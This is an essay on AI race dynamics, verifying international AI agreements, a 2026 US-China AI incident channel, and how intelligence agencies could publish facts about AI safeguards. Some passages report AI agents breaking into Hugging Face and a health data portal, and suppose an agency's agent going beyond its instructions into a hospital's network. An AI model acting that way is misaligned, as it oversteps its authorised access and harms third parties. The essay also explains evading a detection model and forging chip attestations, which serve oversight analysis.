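Missing records also affect what outsiders can infer from the lack of a disaster. If 32 equally dangerous accidents pass without a nuclear explosion, a standard statistical calculation can rule out only a risk above about 9 per cent per accident. If 1,000 do, it can rule out anything above about 0.3 per cent. Someone who learned of the longer list would know of far more accidents, but might judge each one safer than before. However, the 1,000 accidents were not equally dangerous, and minor ones, such as those that dented a bomb's casing, reveal little about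 what happens when a bomber breaks up. The outsider would need to know how many accidents resembled Goldsboro, and the crews who might have known often kept no record.

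## Secrecy, races and international agreements

Like the public, rival governments are outsiders to each other's AI safeguards, but they may respond to what they learn by dropping safeguards of their own. Suppose an accident with a powerful AI system in either of two countries would harm both. If officials in one country think the other skips its safety tests, they have less reason to spend months on theirs, because they would fall behind and still face much of the danger. They would have more reason to be careful if they could check that the other country's safeguards were real.

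Knowing how advanced a rival is can either calm a race or speed it up. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares that case with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had been content to let the American satellite programme run late. After Sputnik he made it a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

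### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

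A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the second team could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To beat a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

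s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is the smaller of 1 and D/e.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a level of 0.6 instead, the second team could expect a payoff of 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, the second team can expect no more than 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. The leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken if its lead grew to 0.5 or if enmity fell to 0.2.

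### Why more knowledge can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compared this public-information case, in which every team knows every team's capability, with two others. In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, where a high µ means that capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does.

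| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because, when a team can't tell whether it is ahead, cutting precautions certainly reduces safety but only might improve its chance of winning. As Armstrong and colleagues noted, this was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. Developers today can compare their models on standard tests, so the other two cases are more relevant.

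With private information, strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take risks, so a reckless team wins only if both are weak. With public information, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information is more dangerous than private information at high µ.

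The paper's abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The table's first two rows don't fit that claim, and the paper acknowledges that public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low. A footnote adds that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build enough trust to reach an agreement.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

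exp(m k₁) / [exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)],

where m is the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the smaller of 1 and D/e, as in the earlier model. The two papers also agree that enmity makes states less careful and that having no information is at least as safe as having private information. They differ on whether public or private information is safer, which is the comparison that matters most for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, private information becomes safer at m = 6.

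Luck makes a race safer mainly by changing how closely matched states behave. If a small lead no longer guarantees victory, a state gains less by cutting corners, and two states that know they are close both become much more careful. If each state's capability is private, states become careful more slowly as luck matters more, and weak states keep taking risks.

They also considered what happens if the loser of the race can cause a disaster too, which is closer to real AI development. Every state then becomes less careful, because it bears all the delay from its own precautions, while its safety depends partly on the other state.

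The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use support their model unevenly. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the hidden capabilities for a dangerous build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead, when under the model it should have relaxed. South Africa fits the model better, as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival responded by building its own.

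Much depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest decisiveness is high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers know what they have to do. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published freely. By 1942 the range had narrowed and the Americans were hiding their results. AI developers now have a fairly clear method, which suggests decisiveness has risen, although a laboratory that is behind could still find a better one.

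Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right and small leads decide the race, publishing capabilities would be dangerous. But both countries can already test each other's commercial models, so an agency that hides what its own versions can do may be keeping little from its rival.

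*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more recent and more pessimistic model, in which rivals who would all suffer from a catastrophe may race as though the risk did not exist, however large it is. A government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway doesn't escape the catastrophe by holding back. On this view, each side needs some assurance that the other will stop, even if both are convinced that AI is dangerous.

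### Knowing a rival's safeguards

None of this shows that rivals are better off not knowing about each other's safeguards. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what teams know about capability. In both models, a team cannot inspect a rival's precautions or prove its own, and can only work out what the rival would rationally do.

The earlier example shows how both teams could gain from proof that safety promises were being kept. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the second team 0.2. If both teams promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would win and get 1, and the second team would get 0.5. But the second team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win the race, with an expected payoff of almost 0.8. The leader would expect this and cut its own safety first.

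Inspectors might catch the second team's cheating early enough for the leader to go back to racing, which would return the second team's payoff to 0.2. If they do this with probability p, the team's expected payoff from cheating is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p). That is less than the 0.5 it gets from keeping its promise if p is more than one half. In this example, catching slightly more than half of all cheating in time is enough to make the promise worth keeping.

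Safeguards are hard to describe without also describing capabilities. An agency could tell a rival that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights without revealing how good the model is. But if the agency said it keeps the model off the internet because the model broke into 40 of 50 test computers, the rival would learn a lot about the model's hacking ability. Test results are the most convincing evidence that a safeguard works, but they usually reveal capabilities too.

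Rivals might also avoid a race through a pact like the one modeled in *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side would lose more by leaving than by staying. When being first is worth a lot, though, it prevents a race only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small. The US government currently seems unlikely to offer such a trade, since President Trump has said he won't share American advances in AI with China.

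### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to build less, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the states reach no agreement, even if both would have kept it.

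Their cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence officers used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, as US newspapers reported in 1999. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even at sites where it had no banned weapons, but doing so made it look as if it was hiding some.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to check, but can also make espionage more effective. A new monitoring method helps only if it increases assurance more than exposure.

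States have sometimes accepted very intrusive inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile plant for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But long-range missiles have few uses, so inspecting a missile plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. A shipyard is harder to open to inspectors, because someone counting battleships may see every other ship in it. AI is more like the shipyard, because the same computers may serve intelligence, weapons design and office work.

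An essay in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns against taking the comparison with nuclear treaties too far. Arms control has useful methods for weighing access against leakage. But some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and a country that hopes for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may see no comparable reason for restraint.

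### Inspecting an agency's computing centre

Suppose the invented agency trains and runs its models in a centre with 20,000 chips, and its government has promised a rival that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without agreed safety tests. If the chips are as fast as the hypothetical hedge fund's, the centre could reach the limit in about 145 days. An inspector who only counted the chips would know that the agency could break the promise within five months, but would not know whether it had done so.

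To find out, the inspector would need to see what the chips had been doing. The logs might show that they spent most of their time ranking intercepted messages, which is allowed. They might also show that the agency started processing much more material in one language in March, and the rival could guess why. During the visit the inspector would pass the cooling plant, the power supply and the network connections, and details of these would be useful to a saboteur. If the centre was smaller than the rival had feared, the rival might conclude it could win the race by speeding up.

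Suppose, using invented figures, that satellite images give the rival a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation in time, counting the chips gives it 40 per cent, and reading the logs gives it 80 per cent. If the rival needs more than 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, only reading the logs is enough. If the agency thinks that showing the logs would endanger its sources, the two governments can't make a deal, even if both are honest and reasonable.

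A promise about how an agency uses a model would be even harder to check. If the agency promised that a person would review every recommendation before anyone acted on it, counting chips or computing operations would not show whether that happened. The inspector would need the recommendations themselves, which an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to show a foreign government.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

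Researchers have proposed ways to provide the same assurance as the logs without showing them to anyone. These methods fall into roughly three groups, which could work together.

Some proposals would use the chips themselves to check compliance. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code computed from its weights. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun a few short stretches to check that the record led from one fingerprint to the next. Some data-centre chips can already sign a statement about the hardware and software in use. But the owner has the chip and may tamper with it. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack showing that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge such statements, and a government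 could spend far more.

The chip's maker may also be a problem. In July 2025, after US lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had back doors. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Even so, a Chinese agency is unlikely to rely on an American chip to send Americans information about its work, and the same is true of an American agency and a Chinese chip.

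Cryptographic proofs depend less on trusting the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency could publish a model's fingerprint and then prove that the model with that fingerprint had passed at least 95 per cent of an agreed set of safety tests, while keeping the weights secret. The mathematics works, but the proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024 a method called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small compared with frontier models. Later methods are faster, but proving an entire training run of a frontier model is much further off.

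The last group relies on people whom both sides accept. Inspectors from a neutral country, or a joint team, could read the records inside the centre and tell the rival only whether the agency had kept its promise. Nuclear scientists have developed a similar method for warheads, called an information barrier, in which a sealed device measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. Because each side may suspect the other of rigging the device, they can build several identical ones, pick one at random to use and take another apart. The same approach might work for a device that reads a computing centre's logs, although software has many more places to hide tampering.

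In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed methods from all these groups and others, such as whistleblower protection. They concluded that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system, but found that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. No government is known to use any of them to check a rival's AI.

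Even a perfect proof about one model would not show that the agency has no other models. The rival would still have to look for secret computing centres, probably with satellites and records of electricity use and chip sales. These methods may detect the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. They are much less effective at detecting the use of a finished model, which an agency could run on a few racks of equipment in a basement.

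### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, which requires far less trust than inspection. At an earlier meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. American officials became interested in a channel with China again in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos.

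US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led their countries' first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

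Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject and had mostly discussed his decision to rename it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Neither government had defined an incident or named the agency that would use the channel, according to the same report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

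Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, an Australian health data portal. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

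On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under the race models, this is a sensible place to start, because a side that shares its method for testing whether an AI model deceives users helps its rival to be careful while revealing little about how good its own models are. Sharing test results would reveal more, and Bessent did not mention doing that.

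Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The extent of the agreement is uncertain because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations, which is a much narrower category. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention a specific military commitment.

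*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. A human is involved in the decision whether an officer approves an AI's list of targets in two seconds or studies it for an hour. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to a military command system, where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is close to its most severe.

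The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of its results is known. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the channel covers intelligence agencies

The public statements leave unclear whether the channel covers AI systems that intelligence agencies run. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models, which could include a government's own, but officials and experts mostly give examples involving companies. No known public rule requires the NSA to report an accident to whoever runs the American end of the channel. The ten practices for AI incidents that the NSA published in October are voluntary.

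An intelligence agency would also have strong reasons not to use the channel. Suppose the invented agency sends an AI agent to explore a foreign telephone company's network, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and gets into a hospital's computers. If the agency sent a full alert, it would help the hospital but also admit to espionage, and the foreign government could use the details to work out how the agent got in. If the agency says nothing and the hospital's systems fail, the foreign government may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

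The agency could send a shorter message saying that an automated system had acted without orders, where it was and how to shut it out. This would keep most of the agency's methods secret. The foreign government might doubt that the system had acted without orders, since a country that had attacked a hospital on purpose could send the same message. It would have more reason to believe the message if the two countries had already exchanged accurate warnings about smaller accidents. Governments will probably use the channel first for commercial models, where they have the least to lose by sending an alert. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when tensions are high, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

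## What could be published without helping an adversary

An agency can publish some facts about a safeguard and withhold others, because facts differ in how much they help a target and how much they inform the public. The invented agency could announce that its model is not allowed to rank domestic messages and still keep the miss rate in the third language secret.

### The case for secrecy

People who know what triggers a detection system can avoid triggering it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, so some customers split larger sums into smaller deposits. Similarly, a target of the message-ranking model who learned its miss rates could switch to the third language, where the model misses four in ten important messages instead of one in ten. If a smuggler sends three messages about a shipment and the misses are independent, switching from a tested language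 to the third raises the chance that the model misses all three from 0.1 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined, which is often called the mosaic effect. Suppose the agency reports that its model missed 10 per cent of important messages overall one year and 15 per cent the next. Between the two reports, it advertises for linguists in a new language, and a budget document shows that this language makes up a sixth of its translation work. If a sixth of important messages are also in that language, and the model is as good as before in the others, a reader can calculate that it misses 40 per cent of those in the new one. An official who reviews one document at a time could easily approve all of these.

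Test results are especially useful to an adversary because testers look for weaknesses. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and then publish it with little harm. The invented agency might need a year to collect enough messages in the third language and retrain its model, and until then the test report would show an adversary how to evade it. The agency may not be able to explain why it won't publish the figure, since naming the language would reveal the weakness. Publishing too much is also a mistake the agency can't correct later, unlike keeping too much secret.

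### Kerckhoffs's principle and outside error-finding

Military cryptographers faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later turned this into a maxim, "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Hall and his co-authors concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on it, because designers who expect nobody to see their work may feel safer than they are.

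Kerckhoffs's principle suits ciphers because everything that must stay secret is in the key, which users can replace if someone steals it. The ranking model has no such key, and its weakness in the third language comes from the whole model and the data used to build it. The principle therefore doesn't show that the agency could safely publish the miss rate.

The principle is more useful as a guide to designing safeguards that still work once published. If reviewers at the agency read a random 500 of the 98,000 skipped messages each day, each message has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being read, whatever its language. If someone sends 300 such messages, there is a 78 per cent chance that a reviewer reads at least one. Someone who knows about the sampling can lower that chance only by sending fewer messages, so the agency could describe this safeguard in full. Banks combine a public safeguard,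 the $10,000 limit, with secret rules for detecting split deposits.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from helping an agency find its errors. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so hiding the flaw leaves it there for an enemy to find. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish.

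Outsiders can't send queries to a classified model, so they would find fewer errors in it than in commercial software. But they could find errors in a published rule. If the agency announced that it tests each model once, before first use, a statistician could object that a model tested in two languages may fail in a third. The agency would benefit only if it acted on the objection. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's similar warning that open-source software is more secure only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

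### Evidence of overclassification

Officials often classify information that would do no harm. The U.S. government's original policy for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, for example, has a paragraph that was marked Secret until a lawsuit made the policy public (U.S. government, 2015). The paragraph tells agencies to classify flaws according to their own classification guidance, and it's hard to see how a foreign government could have used that.

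In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Pentagon's outdated procedures for classification and declassification were "endangering" its mission and leading to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Feinberg also blamed the procedures for delaying the release of critical information and eroding public trust.

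"Incorrect" can mean too little secrecy as well as too much, but an Air Force notice from August specifically described "frequent over-classification" among the hundreds of officials who can make the initial decision to classify information. It attributed this, and their high error rates, to outdated programs, and estimated the department's backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. This evidence weakens the presumption that a classified safeguard must be dangerous to reveal, though it doesn't show that officials overclassify AI safeguards in particular.

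Feinberg's remedy is ACME, an AI system the Air Force developed. A limited version is due within 180 days of the memo, by early April 2027. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification but might also produce those mistakes faster. Faster declassification could also worsen the mosaic effect by giving an adversary more pieces to combine. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the trial would use, so the public knows little about the system's safeguards.

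### Seven classes of safeguard information

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. The table applies seven classes to the invented agency.

| Class | Example from the invented agency | What an adversary gains | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | The model may not rank messages between two people inside the country | Little, if surveillance law already limits such monitoring in public | What the agency has promised not to do |
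| Approval rules | A named office must approve each new language | Almost nothing | Who is responsible if the model fails |
| Test methods | Each language needs its own test on at least 500 old messages | Little from the procedure; a lot from the messages | Whether the tests could detect a serious failure |
| Aggregate results | The model misses 15 per cent of important messages overall | Little from one figure; more in combination with others | Roughly how well the model works |
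| Incident counts | The model ranked domestic messages 12 times last year | Little from a yearly total; a sudden rise may hint at a new operation | Whether a ban is failing |
| Thresholds | The score that puts a message in the top 2,000 | A target to stay below | Little that most readers could use |
| Technical detail | The model's weights, and its miss rate in each language | A way to evade or copy the model | Evidence for experts; little for others |

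The agency could publish the bans and approval rules with almost no security risk. The framework published with NSM-25 made nine government-wide bans public. A foreign spy might learn from the agency's ban that the model won't rank his messages to an accomplice in the same country, but he could already have guessed that from surveillance law.

The agency could publish its test procedures but should withhold the test material. If it published the 500 messages, their senders would learn that the agency had read them. It could publish the rule that each language needs its own test, which would have caught the failure, without revealing anyone's messages. It would have to leave out the list of languages it had tested, because a target could choose one that wasn't on it.

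Aggregate results are safer if they are less precise. If the agency published a miss rate of "between 10 and 20 per cent" instead of 15, the reader who calculated a miss rate of 40 per cent in the third language could say only that it was between 10 and 70. The public would still learn that the model misses at least one important message in ten. The government already does something similar with intelligence spending. By law it discloses the total request for the National Intelligence Program, which excludes the separate budget for military intelligence, but most of the breakdown stays classified. The request for 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

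An incident count means little unless readers know how many of the model's decisions the agency checked. The model ranks about 36.5 million messages a year. If reviewers checked every ranking and found 12 violations of the ban on domestic messages, the ban is working very well. If they checked a random 10,000 and found 12, the true number is probably about 44,000. If the agency published the number of checks along with the number of incidents, the public could judge which case was closer to the truth, and targets would learn nothing that helped them evade surveillance.

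Agencies have a stronger case for keeping thresholds and technical details secret. Cleared overseers can examine them, and most people could make little use of them. Someone wrongly placed on a watchlist by a similar model might want to know its threshold, but a way to appeal would help them more.

### The charter on software flaws

The US government has published rules and totals about secret work before. Agencies such as the NSA find flaws in commercial software that the maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for all users, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010.

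An agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, a board votes. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reconsiders each year, or sooner if criminals or a foreign government start using the flaw.

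The process was secret until 2014, when officials revealed it to rebut a report that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed for two years. They didn't mention that agencies had not properly followed the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Outsiders who had read the 2010 rules would therefore have overestimated the safeguard.

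In 2017 the White House published the unclassified parts of a new charter, saying that accountability was important for confidence in the process. The charter states who sits on the board and what they must weigh, and it favours disclosure in the "vast majority of cases". In the table's terms, the government published its approval rules and kept the technical detail secret. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports that Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also gave an aggregate result, saying the government disclosed about 90 per cent of the flaws it acquired.

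Critics have had trouble checking that figure. The U.S. Congress later required a yearly classified report to its intelligence committees on how many flaws agencies submitted and disclosed, with an unclassified appendix for the public. By early 2025 the public had seen only one appendix, although the requirement went back to 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page. It says agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the board.

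The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws that agencies kept secret. It would be about three if the 90 per cent figure held for that year's new submissions, and 29 if agencies disclosed only half. Some flaws never reach the board, including those an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, so even an accurate 90 per cent figure would overstate the government's openness.

The law also required a count of the disclosed flaws that makers had since repaired. ODNI reported that the number was unknown because intelligence agencies don't collect it. A similar law on AI could fail in the same way if it required agencies to publish miss rates but not to measure them.

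An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zero Day that the public also can't see how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it fixed. Katie Moussouris, who advised the government on cybersecurity, doubts that the board can judge the risk of keeping a flaw secret, since even software makers struggle to trace where their code ends up. Jason Healey of Columbia University worries that an administration could change the default to keeping flaws secret, because most of the process is policy rather than law.

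To check the official claim, the public would need to know how many software flaws the government keeps each year. The government can reasonably argue that this number would hint at the size of its arsenal. But that is a weak reason to withhold it, because a yearly total wouldn't tell a foreign government which software to repair, and foreign governments surely assume that the NSA keeps some flaws.

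AI is making the process harder to manage. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that finding a serious unknown flaw used to take skilled researchers months and that frontier models were sharply reducing that time (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Healey (2026) argued that the coming surge of flaws requires changes to the process. A board that handled a few dozen cases a year could not give thousands the same attention, so its published rules would describe its actual decisions less accurately.

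### The yearly surveillance statistics

The other precedent provides many more numbers. Since 2014 the government has published yearly totals on its use of surveillance powers while keeping the names of targets secret. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that warrantless surveillance under Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before. The number has nearly tripled since 2017, when it was 129,080, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*.

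The totals let the public see trends that no single case would show. The FBI searched its Section 702 data using 7,413 terms associated with Americans in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before. A foreign target learns almost nothing from such totals, because knowing that there are 350,000 targets doesn't tell him whether he is one of them.

The report also shows how an agency can explain an unusual number without revealing the details of a case. In 2025, the NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies that asked for them, nearly twice as many as in 2024. According to ODNI, the increase came from a single intelligence report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure in the United States. The explanation doesn't name the hackers or their victims, but without it a reader might have suspected political spying.

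ODNI often can't explain a change in this way. It attributes such fluctuations in general to factors such as world events, new technology and shifting priorities, and says it can't always disclose the causes. Readers therefore know that the number of Section 702 targets rose by 20 per cent but not why. A target can be one person, a group or a foreign power, so the number of people under surveillance may also be far higher than the number of targets.

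Critics have complained longest that agencies don't publish the number of Americans whose messages they collect because those Americans wrote to a target. Wyden and civil liberties groups have asked for an estimate for more than a decade. In 2017 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that producing one was infeasible, partly because analysts would have to intrude on people's privacy to work out who was American. The privacy objection is fair for an exact count, but a small random sample could give a rough estimate with much less intrusion.

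The statistics may not capture AI use well because they count the search terms that staff enter, and, as Patel warned, staff who question a model may not enter an American's name. A useful supplement for AI might count how many Americans' messages a model had summarised for an analyst. Agencies would have to start logging this before they could publish it.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024, before NSM-25 appeared, Just Security published the most detailed proposals for disclosure. Under these proposals, the government would define "national security system" narrowly and give public examples, so that agencies couldn't use the label to avoid civilian rules. Each agency would list its AI systems, with their purposes, data and risks, and officials outside the agency would check that each system qualified for the label. Agencies would then have to review the lists, impact assessments and effectiveness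 studies for declassification.

A public inventory with redactions would work well for most systems. The invented agency's entry could read, "A model that ranks intercepted messages for analysts, who read the highest-ranked", with the languages blacked out. A target would learn little from this, because anyone would expect an agency with more messages than it can read to sort them by computer. The agency could leave out the few systems whose existence is secret and publish how many it had omitted, so that readers would know the list was incomplete.

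Just Security also called for a yearly report on each agency's AI, with error rates, thresholds, data inputs and the decisions that depended on the systems. It accepted that some details should stay secret, but a target would want to know the thresholds. Publishing error rates makes more sense, if agencies combine them across languages or systems and round them. The case is stronger still for the yearly figures it proposed on how many people in the United States a system affects, since the surveillance statistics show that agencies can publish such totals.

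Outside evaluators with security clearances could check the miss rate in each language, which would be better than publishing it because a target would never see the figures. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed such evaluators for the government's classified AI benchmarks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes further for a hypothetical government project to build AGI, recommending a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to block the training of new models, a specialised internal audit, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

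The surveillance court already makes limited use of cleared outsiders. It can appoint experts in privacy or communications technology to advise it on a case and present arguments that protect individuals. An AI evaluator could have a similar role and publish one sentence a year, such as "The agency tested each model in every language in which it used that model." This sentence would help a target very little. Its value would depend on who chose the evaluators and whether the agency could cancel their clearances after an unwelcome finding.

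Fixed declassification dates suit AI better than most secrets, because models go out of date quickly. The default of ten years is far longer than most models stay in use. The agency could instead release its test reports two years after it retires a model, as long as the replacement doesn't have the same weakness. The reports would come too late to protect anyone from the old model, but staff may test more carefully if they know outsiders will read the results. Agencies also need enough staff to meet the release dates. Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to review significant surveillance court opinions for release, which is manageable for a small number of opinions but would be hopeless for 140 million pages.

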